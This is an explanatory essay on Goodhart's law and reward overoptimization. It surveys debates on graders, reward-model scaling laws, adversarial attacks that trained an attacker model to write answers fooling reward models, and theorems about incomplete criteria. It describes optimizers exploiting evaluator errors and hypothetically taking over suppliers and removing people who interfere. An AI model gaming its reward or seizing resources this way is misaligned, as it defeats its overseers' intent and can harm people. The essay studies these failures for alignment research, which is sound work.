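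We would expect people to fail repeatedly at specifying even simple goals if graders are easy to fool, but also if criteria are hard to complete, so the failures alone don't favour Turner's explanation.

### A child with almost the right values

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, accepted that a system which pursues evaluations will exploit errors in them, but disputed that this was a reason to give up on such systems. He argued that a grader only has to be robust enough that the particular agent it grades cannot exploit its remaining errors, even if it is wrong about some conceivable plans. Turner thought even this unlikely. He put the chance that developers will fail to train such a grader at about 90%, even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the agent, though neither he nor Shah had more than judgment to base a figure on.

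Shah's more important objection was to Turner and Baker's alternative, in which developers instil the right values directly, as with the boy who cares about working hard. Shah asked what would happen if the mother got this slightly wrong. Her son might come to value difficult work for its own sake, enrol in harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse grades. He has no grader to fool and isn't trying to fool anyone, but he still goes wrong because what he pursues differs from what his mother wanted.

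Turner answered that values influence decisions and steer a person's search for plans, but are not the criterion the search optimizes. Someone who loves sweets has thousands of small dispositions that lead to eating them, and would still love sweets without one of them, such as salivating at the word "candy" when hungry. A reflective agent that wanted diamonds would also avoid lines of thought likely to trick it into believing it had made some, because being tricked leads to fewer diamonds. Values need not be perfect either, since a fanatical collector of pink diamonds and a fanatical collector of white ones would both end up making diamonds.

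This reasonably answers the worry about fooled evaluators, but it protects much less against an incomplete criterion. An agent that dislikes being tricked has a reason to reject glass, but no reason to spare a house it doesn't care about, and both collectors might demolish the same house. Turner grants that a superintelligent agent with the wrong values would be lethal. Shah pressed the point with a case where the agent acquires a wrong value rather than lacking a right one. If trainers reward a system for pictures of diamonds because they mistake the pictures for real diamonds, it may come to value pictures, which would not be an error by its own standards.

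Charles Foster, who took Turner's side, said that the design with a grader needs both an actor that pursues the scores and a grader that nobody can exploit, while the design with direct values needs only an actor that cares about the right thing. Shah replied that both designs depend on judging accurately what a system does, since trainers who can't do that will instil the wrong values. An exact evaluator meets Foster's extra requirement of a grader that nobody can exploit. Both designs then have the same remaining problem, that the actor may not pursue what its designers want, and Shah's hard-working boy is the relevant example.

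The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thought Turner's argument applied only to simple graders that are never updated, that consider a plan's consequences but ignore signs that the plan is suspicious, and that face an enormous space of plans. A grader that compared each plan with a billion stored patterns could lose a few of them without much changing, just like the person who loves sweets. Byrnes also argued that direct values only hide the conflict. If a programmer and a machine understand "diamond" differently, the programmer sees the machine exploiting a loophole where the machine sees a clever way to make diamonds. He and Turner later discussed this, and Turner blamed much of the apparent disagreement on unclear writing.

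An exact evaluator with a fixed criterion is a static grader in Byrnes's sense. It applies the same incomplete standard to the millionth plan as to the first. Updating it could help, but the update would have to change the criterion, because the evaluator already computes the current one without error. A criterion that included whether a plan looks suspicious would probably be closer to the intent, but would be much harder to compute exactly.

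### Curves that show evaluation error alone

The exchange consisted of arguments and thought experiments, but researchers have also measured what happens when they optimize hard against a fallible evaluator. Gao and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate evaluation error by using a gold model as the standard for the smaller proxy models. If they had used best-of-k sampling on the gold model itself, the expected gold score could never have fallen as k grew, whatever a human reader thought of the winning answers.

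The gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies between 3 million and 3 billion. As the proxies grew, the coefficient β, which governs the downturn, shrank smoothly. More data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. One would expect both trends if the downturn comes from the difference between E and C.

Turner and Baker's argument predicts that a more capable actor will exploit a given grader more. Gao and colleagues optimized models of two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimization because it started out better, but for both models the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes and thought their models too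 weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

Their formula for reinforcement learning also bears on Byrnes's point about graders that never change. With d again the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows

R = d(α − β log d).

If developers split the run into k equal rounds and train a new proxy on fresh labels before each, the formula predicts

R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

a gain of βd log k. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and it must break down for very large k. In this experiment the fresh labels would come from the same gold model, so they would improve E without changing C. People who supplied fresh labels could also notice something that the original question left out.

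Later work found the same curve with direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model as a grader. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred a model's answers as the gold score, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted it well. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse. This gives some support to Shah's view that the problem remains without a grader, although such a model still learns an implicit score from the same limited data.

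### Training reward models against attack

If fallible reward models are the trouble, developers can try to make them harder to fool. The most direct way is adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that fool the model and then training it on them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, built an automatic attacker along the lines that Turner and Baker feared. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that a target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. The attacker's reward was

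E₁ − λE₂,

where E₁ is the target's score, E₂ is the second model's score and λ is a weight, usually greater than 1. It applied only when E₁ was above the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt.

The attacks worked on leading reward models. Human annotators agreed that the attacker's answer was worse in 100% of sampled pairs for a 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter model. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to answers with gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the largest to answers without punctuation. These are evaluation errors however the criterion is interpreted, because nobody who asks for a good answer wants gibberish.

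Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each marked as worse than an ordinary answer, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded. Language models trained on the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on a conventional one. The procedure took about three times the computing time of standard training.

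A reward model can still be inexact after two rounds without further success, because the attack depends on disagreement between two models. If both overrate the same bad answer, the attacker gets no reward for finding it. The results are also difficult to check. On the 70-billion-parameter model, humans confirmed 83% of the attacks, but a large language model acting as judge confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that such judges may also be fooled by adversarial answers.

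Work from 2026 also made real but limited progress. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several kinds of adversarial training. Language models trained on the resulting reward models drifted less from their starting point, and a judge model preferred their answers. Raising the strength of the adversarial training from medium to high made no significant difference to the judge's preferences. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the reward model, and found severe failures on particular types of exploit. To correct these failures, it finds the directions in a model's internal activity associated with such exploits and removes their influence on the final score, without retraining.

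All of these methods try to bring E closer to C. They take the right verdict from a gold model, a judge or a set of labelled pairs, and if that source omits something, a hardened reward model will omit it more reliably.

### Robust to the wrong changes

Hardening an evaluator can also create a new fault. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers for images of handwritten digits. An attacker can often change such a classifier's answer by altering the pixels so slightly that a person sees the same digit. The usual defence is to train the classifier to keep its answer under every change below a certain size. Tramèr and colleagues looked for the opposite failure, in which a small change turns one digit into another and the classifier keeps its old answer.

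A program took an image, found the closest image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it within a fixed limit. Fifty test images were also altered by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched images. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, 37% of the program's alterations succeeded, compared with 88% of those made by hand.

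On the program's successful images at that limit, an undefended classifier agreed with the new human label 51% of the time. Five robust classifiers agreed between 8% and 27% of the time, though some were designed to resist smaller or different kinds of change. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of classifiers against increasingly large changes, and those that were more robust in the usual sense agreed with people less often on these images. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but classifiers trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

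The most telling case is a classifier whose designers had proved that, for at least 87% of test images, it would give the correct original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof was valid, but on the handmade images, which stayed within that limit, the classifier agreed with people only 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

This classifier makes errors in judging digits. Its designers required that its answer not change for any change to the input within the limit, and they checked this criterion by proof. They made no error in the check, but the criterion did not match what they wanted. Some changes within the limit really do produce a different digit, so the answer should change too.

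A better definition is hard to find because, as Tramèr and colleagues prove, constructing a distance measure that perfectly separates the digits is at least as hard as solving the whole classification problem. If a measure placed every image of a 3 closer to every other 3 than to any other digit, and likewise for the rest, anyone could use it to classify any image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

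Reward models probably face a similar difficulty. Bukharin and colleagues automatically label the attacker's answers as worse because they are unusual and a second model scores them low. This is safe for gibberish, but an unusual answer that was better would get the same label, and the reward model would learn to reject it. Accuracy on a standard test of reward models rose slightly after the training, from 83.3% to 84.0%, so there is no sign of broad damage. However, a test made of ordinary answers would contain few that are both unusual and better.

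## How an exactly computed criterion fails when something is left out

When an exactly computed criterion leaves out something people care about, the damage usually comes from competition for a resource. The omitted thing uses the same money, time or space as something the criterion counts, so the optimizer moves the resource to what is counted.

Suppose a town has a budget of 100 to divide between roads, x, and parks, y, so that x + y ≤ 100. The residents' intent is V = √x + √y. Roads and parks matter equally to them, and each extra unit of spending on either one adds less to V than the one before. The criterion, C = √x, covers only roads, and the evaluator computes it without error. The town starts by spending 10 on each and leaving 80 unspent.

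| Spending | Roads x | Parks y | Criterion C | Intent V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 3.16 | 6.32 |
| Unspent money used up | 90 | 10 | 9.49 | 12.65 |
| Half the parks money moved | 95 | 5 | 9.75 | 11.98 |
| One unit left for parks | 99 | 1 | 9.95 | 10.95 |
| Highest C | 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Highest V | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |

The optimizer first spends the idle money on roads. The parks lose nothing, and V doubles. Anyone who checked the results at this stage would conclude that C was a good proxy.

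At (90, 10) the slack is gone, and C can rise further only if money leaves the parks. Moving the next unit adds 0.05 to V through better roads and subtracts 0.16 through worse parks. C includes only the gain, so the optimizer keeps moving money to roads. It stops at (100, 0) only because park spending can't go below zero. The last unit does the most harm. It raises C by 0.05 and lowers V by 0.95, more than a third of V's whole decline. Over this second stage, C rises by about 5% and V falls by 21%.

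The town still ends better off than it began, with V at 10.00 compared with 6.32, but well below where it was halfway. If it had started at (30, 30), where V is 10.95, it would have ended worse off.

The assumption that the optimizer uses the slack first is only partly justified by the criterion. C is 9.49 at both (90, 10) and (90, 0), so it is the same whether the town keeps its parks or closes them without gaining anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, point out that in the worst case an optimizer could, from the start, destroy a great deal of an omitted quantity for almost no gain. They call an optimizer efficient if it avoids such waste. The table assumes an efficient optimizer, which is the more favorable case.

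### How bad the end is

The optimizer's calculation doesn't include V, so the optimizer finishes at (100, 0) whatever the residents want. The shape of V determines how much worse off this leaves them.

| Intent V | At (10, 10) | At (90, 10) | At (100, 0) | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| √x + √y | 6.32 | 12.65 | 10.00 | 14.14 |
| ln x + ln y | 4.61 | 6.80 | −∞ | 7.82 |
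| the smaller of x and y | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 |

If roads and parks were perfect substitutes, as in the first row, the residents would lose nothing. *When Goodharting is optimal* argues that some behaviour that looks like a clear Goodhart failure is optimal, and it lists linear rather than diminishing returns among the factors that matter. It also suggests that people fear such results because they implicitly know the criterion lacks some key information.

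With square roots, V falls steeply as the parks run out of money, but it can't fall far, because √y is never less than zero. With logarithms, V falls without bound as y approaches zero. It is 4.60 at (99, 1), about where it started, and zero at (99.99, 0.01). As x goes from 99 to 100, ln x rises only from 4.60 to 4.61.

The product xy ranks every division of the budget in the same order as ln x + ln y, but its lowest value is zero rather than minus infinity. The two lead to different choices when there is risk. Someone whose intent was logarithmic would refuse any gamble with a chance of losing the parks entirely, however small the chance and however large the finite prize. Few people feel that way about parks, though many might about food. For residents whose intent is √x + √y, (100, 0) is as good as (25, 25), so leaving parks out of the criterion is as bad for them as throwing away half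 the budget.

### Variables that the criterion leaves free

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimizing over n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He added that if people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, in which people get what they asked for instead of what they wanted.

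The values become extreme because C gives a missing variable no weight. A resident who valued parks somewhat less than roads would still stop building roads once another mile destroyed too much parkland. An optimizer of C will give up any amount of parkland for any gain in C, so it stops only at a physical limit or when no further gain is possible. Russell's "often" is necessary because a variable that has no connection with the objective may stay where it is.

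The system can fail this way without making a mistake. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* reproduces the passage around the remark, in which Russell says his main concern about advanced AI is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", where quality means the expected utility of the outcome. If the utility function leaves something out, better decisions by that standard bring the outcome closer to the extreme values.

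One might hope to avoid this by asking for an ordinary amount instead of the maximum. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* grants that Russell's statement isn't obviously true in that case, but finds a version of the problem there too. Suppose a system has to keep the number of widgets, N, at 15, and its criterion is −(N − 15)². If chance events disturb production, the expected score is

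−var(N) − (mean of N − 15)².

An ordinary factory that averages 15 widgets with a variance of 4 scores −4, while one with the same average and a variance of 0.01 scores −0.01. To reach the higher score, the system might build vast spare capacity, take over its suppliers and remove people who could interfere. The average output is still ordinary, but the variance is extremely low, and the criterion leaves out everything the system uses up to steady production. How far a real system would go depends on what it can do, and a factory controller that only operates a few valves could do little of this.

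### Edge instantiation

In *Edge instantiation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the title phrase to name the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to lie at a strange extreme of what is possible. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard once suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, with pictures of smiling people as training examples. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces.

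This works like the town's budget, with matter in place of money. A fixed amount of matter makes the most faces when each face is as small as possible. Nobody specified a size, because every smile they had in mind was about as wide as a mouth. This is a criterion gap if the criterion was the number of smile-shaped objects, and an evaluation error if it was the number of smiling humans.

A second example asks a machine to fill a cauldron, and the criterion gives more points for more water. The machine floods the workshop. *Edge instantiation* then works through some repairs:

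- The designers forbid the machine to move more than 50 kilograms. It builds other machines, within the limit, and they flood the workshop.
- The designers give 1 point for at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so that extra water earns nothing. The machine can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by refilling the cauldron again and again in case something removes the water.

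Each repair rules out one extreme, and the new maximum lies at another. Yudkowsky presents this as a hypothesis about advanced systems, without experimental evidence. He also allows that if human values were simple enough to write down in full, the highest-scoring strategy would be what people wanted, however extreme it looked.

The trouble with (100, 0) is where it lies on the edge of what the town can afford, not that it lies on the edge at all. The residents' own favourite, (50, 50), is on that edge too.

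### Dantzig's diet

George Dantzig invented the simplex method, a procedure for linear programming, which means maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum subject to linear limits. One of its first tests was to find the cheapest adequate diet. In 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 person-days solving a version with 77 foods and 9 nutritional requirements. Their diet cost $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than the one the economist George Stigler had found with a rule of thumb.

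*The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990) recounts how Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight in the early 1950s, and how he decided to let a computer choose his meals. He no longer cared about cost but wanted to feel full on fewer than 1,500 calories a day, so he told the program to maximize the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. He fed data on more than 500 foods into an IBM 701 and promised to eat whatever diet it chose.

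Dantzig's first menu was odd but possible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. His source had listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so the program counted all of it as solid food. This was an evaluation error, because the vinegar scored highly for dry weight it didn't have. Dantzig decided vinegar was not a food and ran the program again.

The next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig reports no mistake in the data this time. Bouillon cubes are dry and mostly salt, which has weight but no calories, and the nutritional requirements set no upper limit on salt. He tried four cubes in a cup of hot water at breakfast and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the requirements had no such limit, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. The people who wrote the requirements had relied on eaters to limit their own salt,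 but the program had no constraint that did this.

Dantzig limited himself to three cubes a day, which he describes as the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming. The program then prescribed two pounds of bran a day. When he limited bran too, it prescribed two pounds of blackstrap molasses, which apparently had much the same nutritional content. His wife, Anne, had been studying the menus, and she then used a few good ideas from them in a diet of her own, on which he lost 22 pounds.

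Part of the strangeness comes from linear programming itself. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the region that the limits allow, where most of the variables are zero. The clerks' problem has nine equations, so it always has a cheapest diet of at most nine foods. Real appetites aren't linear, since the hundredth bouillon cube is much less welcome than the first. John D. Cook, discussing a rule of thumb from spacecraft design, says that an optimum at an extreme point may be a sign that something in the model is unrealistic. This warning is useful only to someone who looks at the answer before acting on it, as the Dantzigs did.

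The sequence from bouillon to bran to molasses resembles Yudkowsky's cauldron example, where each fix exposes another extreme. It is also mildly encouraging, because two pounds of molasses is much less absurd than 200 bouillon cubes. Patching seems to have been making progress on a problem with 500 foods and a cook who reviewed every menu.

### A theorem about incomplete criteria

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned the mechanism into a theorem. They describe the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L, each of which people want more of. In the notation used here, their model has these parts:

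- The intent V depends on all L attributes, is continuous and increases strictly with each.
- The criterion C has the same properties but depends on fewer than L of them.
- A state is possible only if cost(s) ≤ 0, where the cost is continuous and also increases strictly with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value, its floor.

The optimizer changes the state gradually and may take any path through possible states, as long as C eventually approaches its highest possible value, or grows without limit if it has none. The results therefore don't depend on the algorithm.

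Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a website that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. V is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. With only two attributes, this would be the town's problem, with x and y as the squares of the attributes. Suppose the site starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), where V is 16, and the criterion includes only revenue and engagement. If no attribute can fall below zero, using up the slack in the constraint raises V to about 19.5, close to its maximum of 20. The optimizer then cuts diversity and well-being to zero to increase revenue and engagement further, which lowers V to about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the criterion, and each time V eventually fell below its starting value.

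Their first theorem is that if the process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, the optimizer could lower it slightly, which would reduce the cost, and use the reduction to raise an attribute that C includes. That would increase C, so the process had not yet reached its maximum.

That need not be a disaster, since the floor may be high enough to be acceptable. The second theorem gives a condition under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. The condition is that, for every level u, the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and are worth at least u is compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Moving far enough in any direction must then lead to states that either exceed the cost limit or are worth less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove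 that this condition holds exactly when, for every u, every incomplete criterion and every omitted attribute, a low enough floor for that attribute guarantees that V ends at u or below.

An example from Neth illustrates the proof. Let V = x + y and C = x, with the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and take u = 0. Among the affordable states with V ≥ 0, C is highest at about (4.318, −4.318). Compactness guarantees that this maximum exists. Lowering y slightly from there allows x to rise slightly, so C can still increase, but only at states where V < 0. An optimizer that keeps raising C must end up among those states, provided that y can fall that far.

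| Floor of y | Highest possible x | V at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

x cannot exceed 4.33, however low y goes. Lowering the floor on y from 0 to −100 raises the optimizer's criterion by less than 0.08 and reduces V by about 100.

Conversely, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if some of these sets are not compact, there is an incomplete criterion and a path along which C rises as far as possible while V keeps returning to at least u. Neth gives a simple example with the constraint x + y ≤ 5, V = x + 2y and C = y. The optimizer keeps lowering x to raise y, and V rises forever because each one-unit trade subtracts 1 from V and adds 2.

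### Which assumption carries the weight

The optimizer cuts omitted attributes because the cost function increases with every attribute. All the attributes therefore compete for one resource, and cutting an omitted one always frees some of that resource for the optimizer to use. The first theorem assumes little else. In practice, some omitted things don't compete with the criterion in this way, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

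How much harm overoptimization does depends on how low the attributes' floors are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that their assumptions guarantee that "eventually overoptimization occurs", but Neth objects that this holds only if some floor is low enough. With a floor of 0 in the example above, V rises from 4 to 4.25 if the process starts at (2, 2), but falls from 6 to 4.25 if it starts at (3, 3). The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it can't explain why only the second is harmful. The attributes in the website example also can't fall indefinitely, as the second theorem supposes they can. Below zero, the sum of squares stops behaving like a cost function, because lowering an attribute further would use up more of the limit.

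Neth also objects that compactness excludes too much, because it rules out every intent that is bounded below. Suppose the value of a state is 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1. This ranks all states as x + y does, so the optimizer ends in the same corner. But every feasible state has a value of at least 0, however negative its y, so the set for u = 0 is unbounded and the condition fails. The failure consists of choosing a lower-ranked state, so a condition that can change while the ranking stays the same is a poor test for it.

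Both objections seem right. They don't affect the first theorem or the tradeoff between measured and omitted quantities, but they greatly weaken the claim that an incomplete criterion must cause arbitrarily large harm. That claim requires that something people care about can get worse almost without limit.

### Forgotten goods and misjudged ones

Omission is the extreme case of giving something too little weight, and with a logarithmic intent it is possible to calculate exactly how much more it costs. Suppose a household sends a shopper to market with a budget B. Its intent is

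V = w₁ ln x₁ + … + wₖ ln xₖ,

where xⱼ is the amount of good j and the weights wⱼ are positive and add up to 1. Let pⱼ be the price of good j and fⱼ = pⱼxⱼ/B the share of the budget that goes to it. Since xⱼ = fⱼB/pⱼ, V splits into two parts:

V = Σ wⱼ ln fⱼ + Σ wⱼ ln(B/pⱼ).

The shopper controls only the first part. It is highest when the last penny spent on each good adds the same amount to it, so wⱼ/fⱼ is the same for every good. Because the wⱼ and the fⱼ each add up to 1, the best shares are fⱼ = wⱼ.

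Now suppose the household writes down the wrong weights, qⱼ, and the shopper follows them perfectly. The shopper spends the shares qⱼ, and the household loses

Σ wⱼ ln wⱼ − Σ wⱼ ln qⱼ = Σ wⱼ ln(wⱼ/qⱼ).

The right-hand side is the definition of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true weights from the stated ones. Earlier it measured how far an optimized model had drifted from the original, and here it measures how much a misstated criterion costs. A loss of d does the same damage as shrinking the budget by a factor of e^−d, which gives the numbers a plain meaning. For two goods that really matter equally:

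| Stated weights | Loss in V | Equivalent cut in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | none |
| 60% and 40% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.51 | 40% |
| 99% and 1% | 1.61 | 80% |
| 99.9% and 0.1% | 2.76 | 94% |
| 100% and 0% | infinite | no budget is large enough |

Moderate errors in the weights cause small losses, but leaving a good off the list causes an infinite loss, even if the good matters very little. If a good has a true weight of 1% and the household lists it at 0.1%, the loss equals a 1.4% cut in the budget. Listing something useless does much less harm, since giving it 10% of the weight only wastes 10% of the money. So a household with these preferences should list anything that might matter.

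The loss is infinite because the logarithm makes every good indispensable, which is reasonable for water but not for tea. With the square-root utilities of the town's residents, forgetting one of two equally important goods is as bad as losing half the budget, a serious but finite loss.

### Everything listed, at the wrong rate

The shopper's tolerance for wrong weights depends on the form of both the criterion and the intent. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study criteria that, like the intent, include every attribute and increase with each, but trade them off at different rates than the intent does. Their theorem concerns the frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. When the possible amounts of the attributes are bounded, unlimited optimization of some such criterion is certain to bring V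 to a level u or below if and only if V is that low somewhere on the frontier.

The town's frontier is the line x + y = 100, and V is lowest at its two ends, so a criterion that counts both roads and parks can still do as much damage as one that omits parks. For example, C = x + 0.9y is 95 for an even split, 99 for (90, 10) and 100 for (100, 0). Maximizing C therefore gives the parks nothing, although their weight is 90% of the roads' weight. Maximizing ln x + 0.9 ln y, which has the same relative weights, would divide the money about 53 to 47 and bring V within 0.01 of its maximum.

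Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant whose AI manager aims to increase both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but reduce satisfaction. Some criteria that reward both quantities still reach their maximum when the manager sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

The theorem shows only that such criteria exist, not how likely anyone is to write one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the other bad criteria in their work are rather contrived. In one, a railway controller values three of the four settings of a junction correctly but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. A designer would be unlikely to make precisely that mistake, but people add up quantities with roughly the right weights whenever they write a scoring sheet.

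## When optimizing an incomplete criterion does harm and when it does not

Strong optimization of an incomplete criterion doesn't always do harm. In *Constructing Goodhart*, the AI researcher John Wentworth looks for a simple model in which optimizing something close to the goal gives worse results than not optimizing at all, and finds the task "surprisingly non-trivial". He starts with a proxy that equals the goal plus unrelated noise. Under a wide range of assumptions, optimizing this proxy harder still improves the goal on average, because the highest proxy scores tend to occur where the goal and the noise are both high.

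Wentworth uses the old story of a Soviet nail factory that was judged by the number of nails it made. The value of its output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. An extra machine raises the number without changing the other two, so the count is a good guide to buying machines. A smaller mould also raises the number but makes each nail smaller, so the count is a bad guide to choosing moulds. A proxy is safe if the managers' choices can affect the goal only through it.

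A second path is not enough to cause harm. If the mould is making giant useless nails, shrinking it improves both their number and their size. Harm can begin at the frontier, where every improvement in one thing makes something else worse. Wentworth expects most working organizations to be near it, because everyone quickly agrees to changes that have no downside. Even there, pushing for more nails may help at first if the factory has been making too few nails and perfecting them too much.

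A reader offered a compact version in which the goal is to maximize x + y on the circle x² + y² = 2 and the proxy is x. The best point is (1, 1), where x + y = 2, but maximizing x leads to (√2, 0), where x + y ≈ 1.41. Wentworth replied that the model also needs the points inside the circle, where x can increase without y decreasing, because otherwise it isn't clear why anyone would have thought x was a good proxy.

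People disagree about how much slack real systems have. One critic of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem objects that it assumes every improvement requires giving something up, whereas a person who sleeps on the floor for no reason can move to the bed without giving anything up. An optimizer much more capable than the people before it would probably find a lot of slack they had missed. That would delay the harm and give the proxy a longer record of success.

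### Goal plus independent error

Even the noise model can fail if the noise is of the wrong kind. Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas explain when this happens in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the proofs. Write the score as

E = V + X,

where X is the whole discrepancy between score and intent. Let v(t) be the average of V among outcomes that score at least t, and v₀ the average of V among all outcomes. If X is independent of V, the result depends on the tail of X, meaning how quickly larger and larger discrepancies become rare.

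- If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) → 0 and V has a finite mean but no upper limit, then v(t) → ∞.
- If X is subexponential, and V has a finite mean and a tail so much lighter that tᵖP(V > t)/P(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1, then v(t) → v₀.

Subexponential means that when two independent draws of X have a very large sum, it is almost always because one of them is huge. In the second case, all the selection eventually goes into finding large discrepancies, and V ends up no better than with no selection. Kwa and Thomas call this catastrophic, by analogy with "catastrophic forgetting" in neural networks. One reader objected to the word because the result is no worse than the starting point.

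A small example shows how much the tail matters. Suppose half of all answers are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0). A good answer reaches the threshold t if its error is at least t − 1, while a bad one needs an error of at least t. The share of good answers among those that pass is therefore

v(t) = r/(1 + r), with r = P(X ≥ t − 1)/P(X ≥ t).

The table compares a normal error with standard deviation 1, an exponential error with P(X ≥ x) = e^−x, and a power-law error with P(X ≥ x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1.

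| Threshold t | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

With normal error, each additional point of error in an answer's favor is much rarer than the last, so a bad answer rarely gets the extra point it needs to match a good one. A one-point difference in quality stops mattering with power-law error, because an error of 100 is nearly as common as one of 99. At a threshold of 2, however, the power-law column looks the best of the three.

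El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the exponential and power-law patterns for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. They call the exponential pattern weak Goodhart, because further optimization is useless, and the power-law pattern strong Goodhart, because further optimization is harmful. Their results suggest that with a power-law discrepancy and a correlation of 0.9 between the proxy and the goal, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

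When the goal and the discrepancy both have power-law tails, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal's is heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers approaches 1, and if the discrepancy's is heavier, that correlation eventually turns negative. The change can appear only under very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, it happens only at about the top one in four million, so a trial with a few thousand candidates would not have revealed the problem.

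Heavy tails also weaken the usual safeguard of keeping the KL divergence from the original model small. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. With the power-law error above, one in every 10,000 of a model's answers could have an error over a million. The average score would then rise by about 150 at a KL divergence of about 0.003, while the average quality of the answers would hardly change.

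### Four outcomes

Later work has extended this analysis to discrepancies that depend on the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) reports that this work adds a benign case, in which optimization remains useful. With El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, this makes four outcomes.

| Outcome | What v(t) does as t rises | A case in which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | keeps rising | normal error, independent of V |
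| Weak | levels off above v₀ | bounded V, independent exponential error |
| Strong | falls beyond some t | bounded V, independent power-law error |
| Infinite | falls without limit | error with its thickest tail where V is worst |

The last outcome is impossible if X is independent of V. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the appendix to Kwa and Thomas's essay, gives a short proof. For any fixed X, requiring a score of at least t discards the values of V below t − X, and discarding low values of V cannot lower its average. Selecting on a proxy with independent error is therefore never worse than choosing at random.

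That guarantee no longer holds when the discrepancy depends on V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy has zero mean and the same variance at every value of V, so the evaluator looks equally reliable everywhere. But the discrepancy's tail gets thicker as V gets worse, so the highest scores come from the worst outcomes and v(t) → −∞.

Dependence does not always produce a hidden downturn. If V and X are jointly normal with mean zero, the average V at a score of e is

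e × (Var(V) + Cov(V, X))/Var(E).

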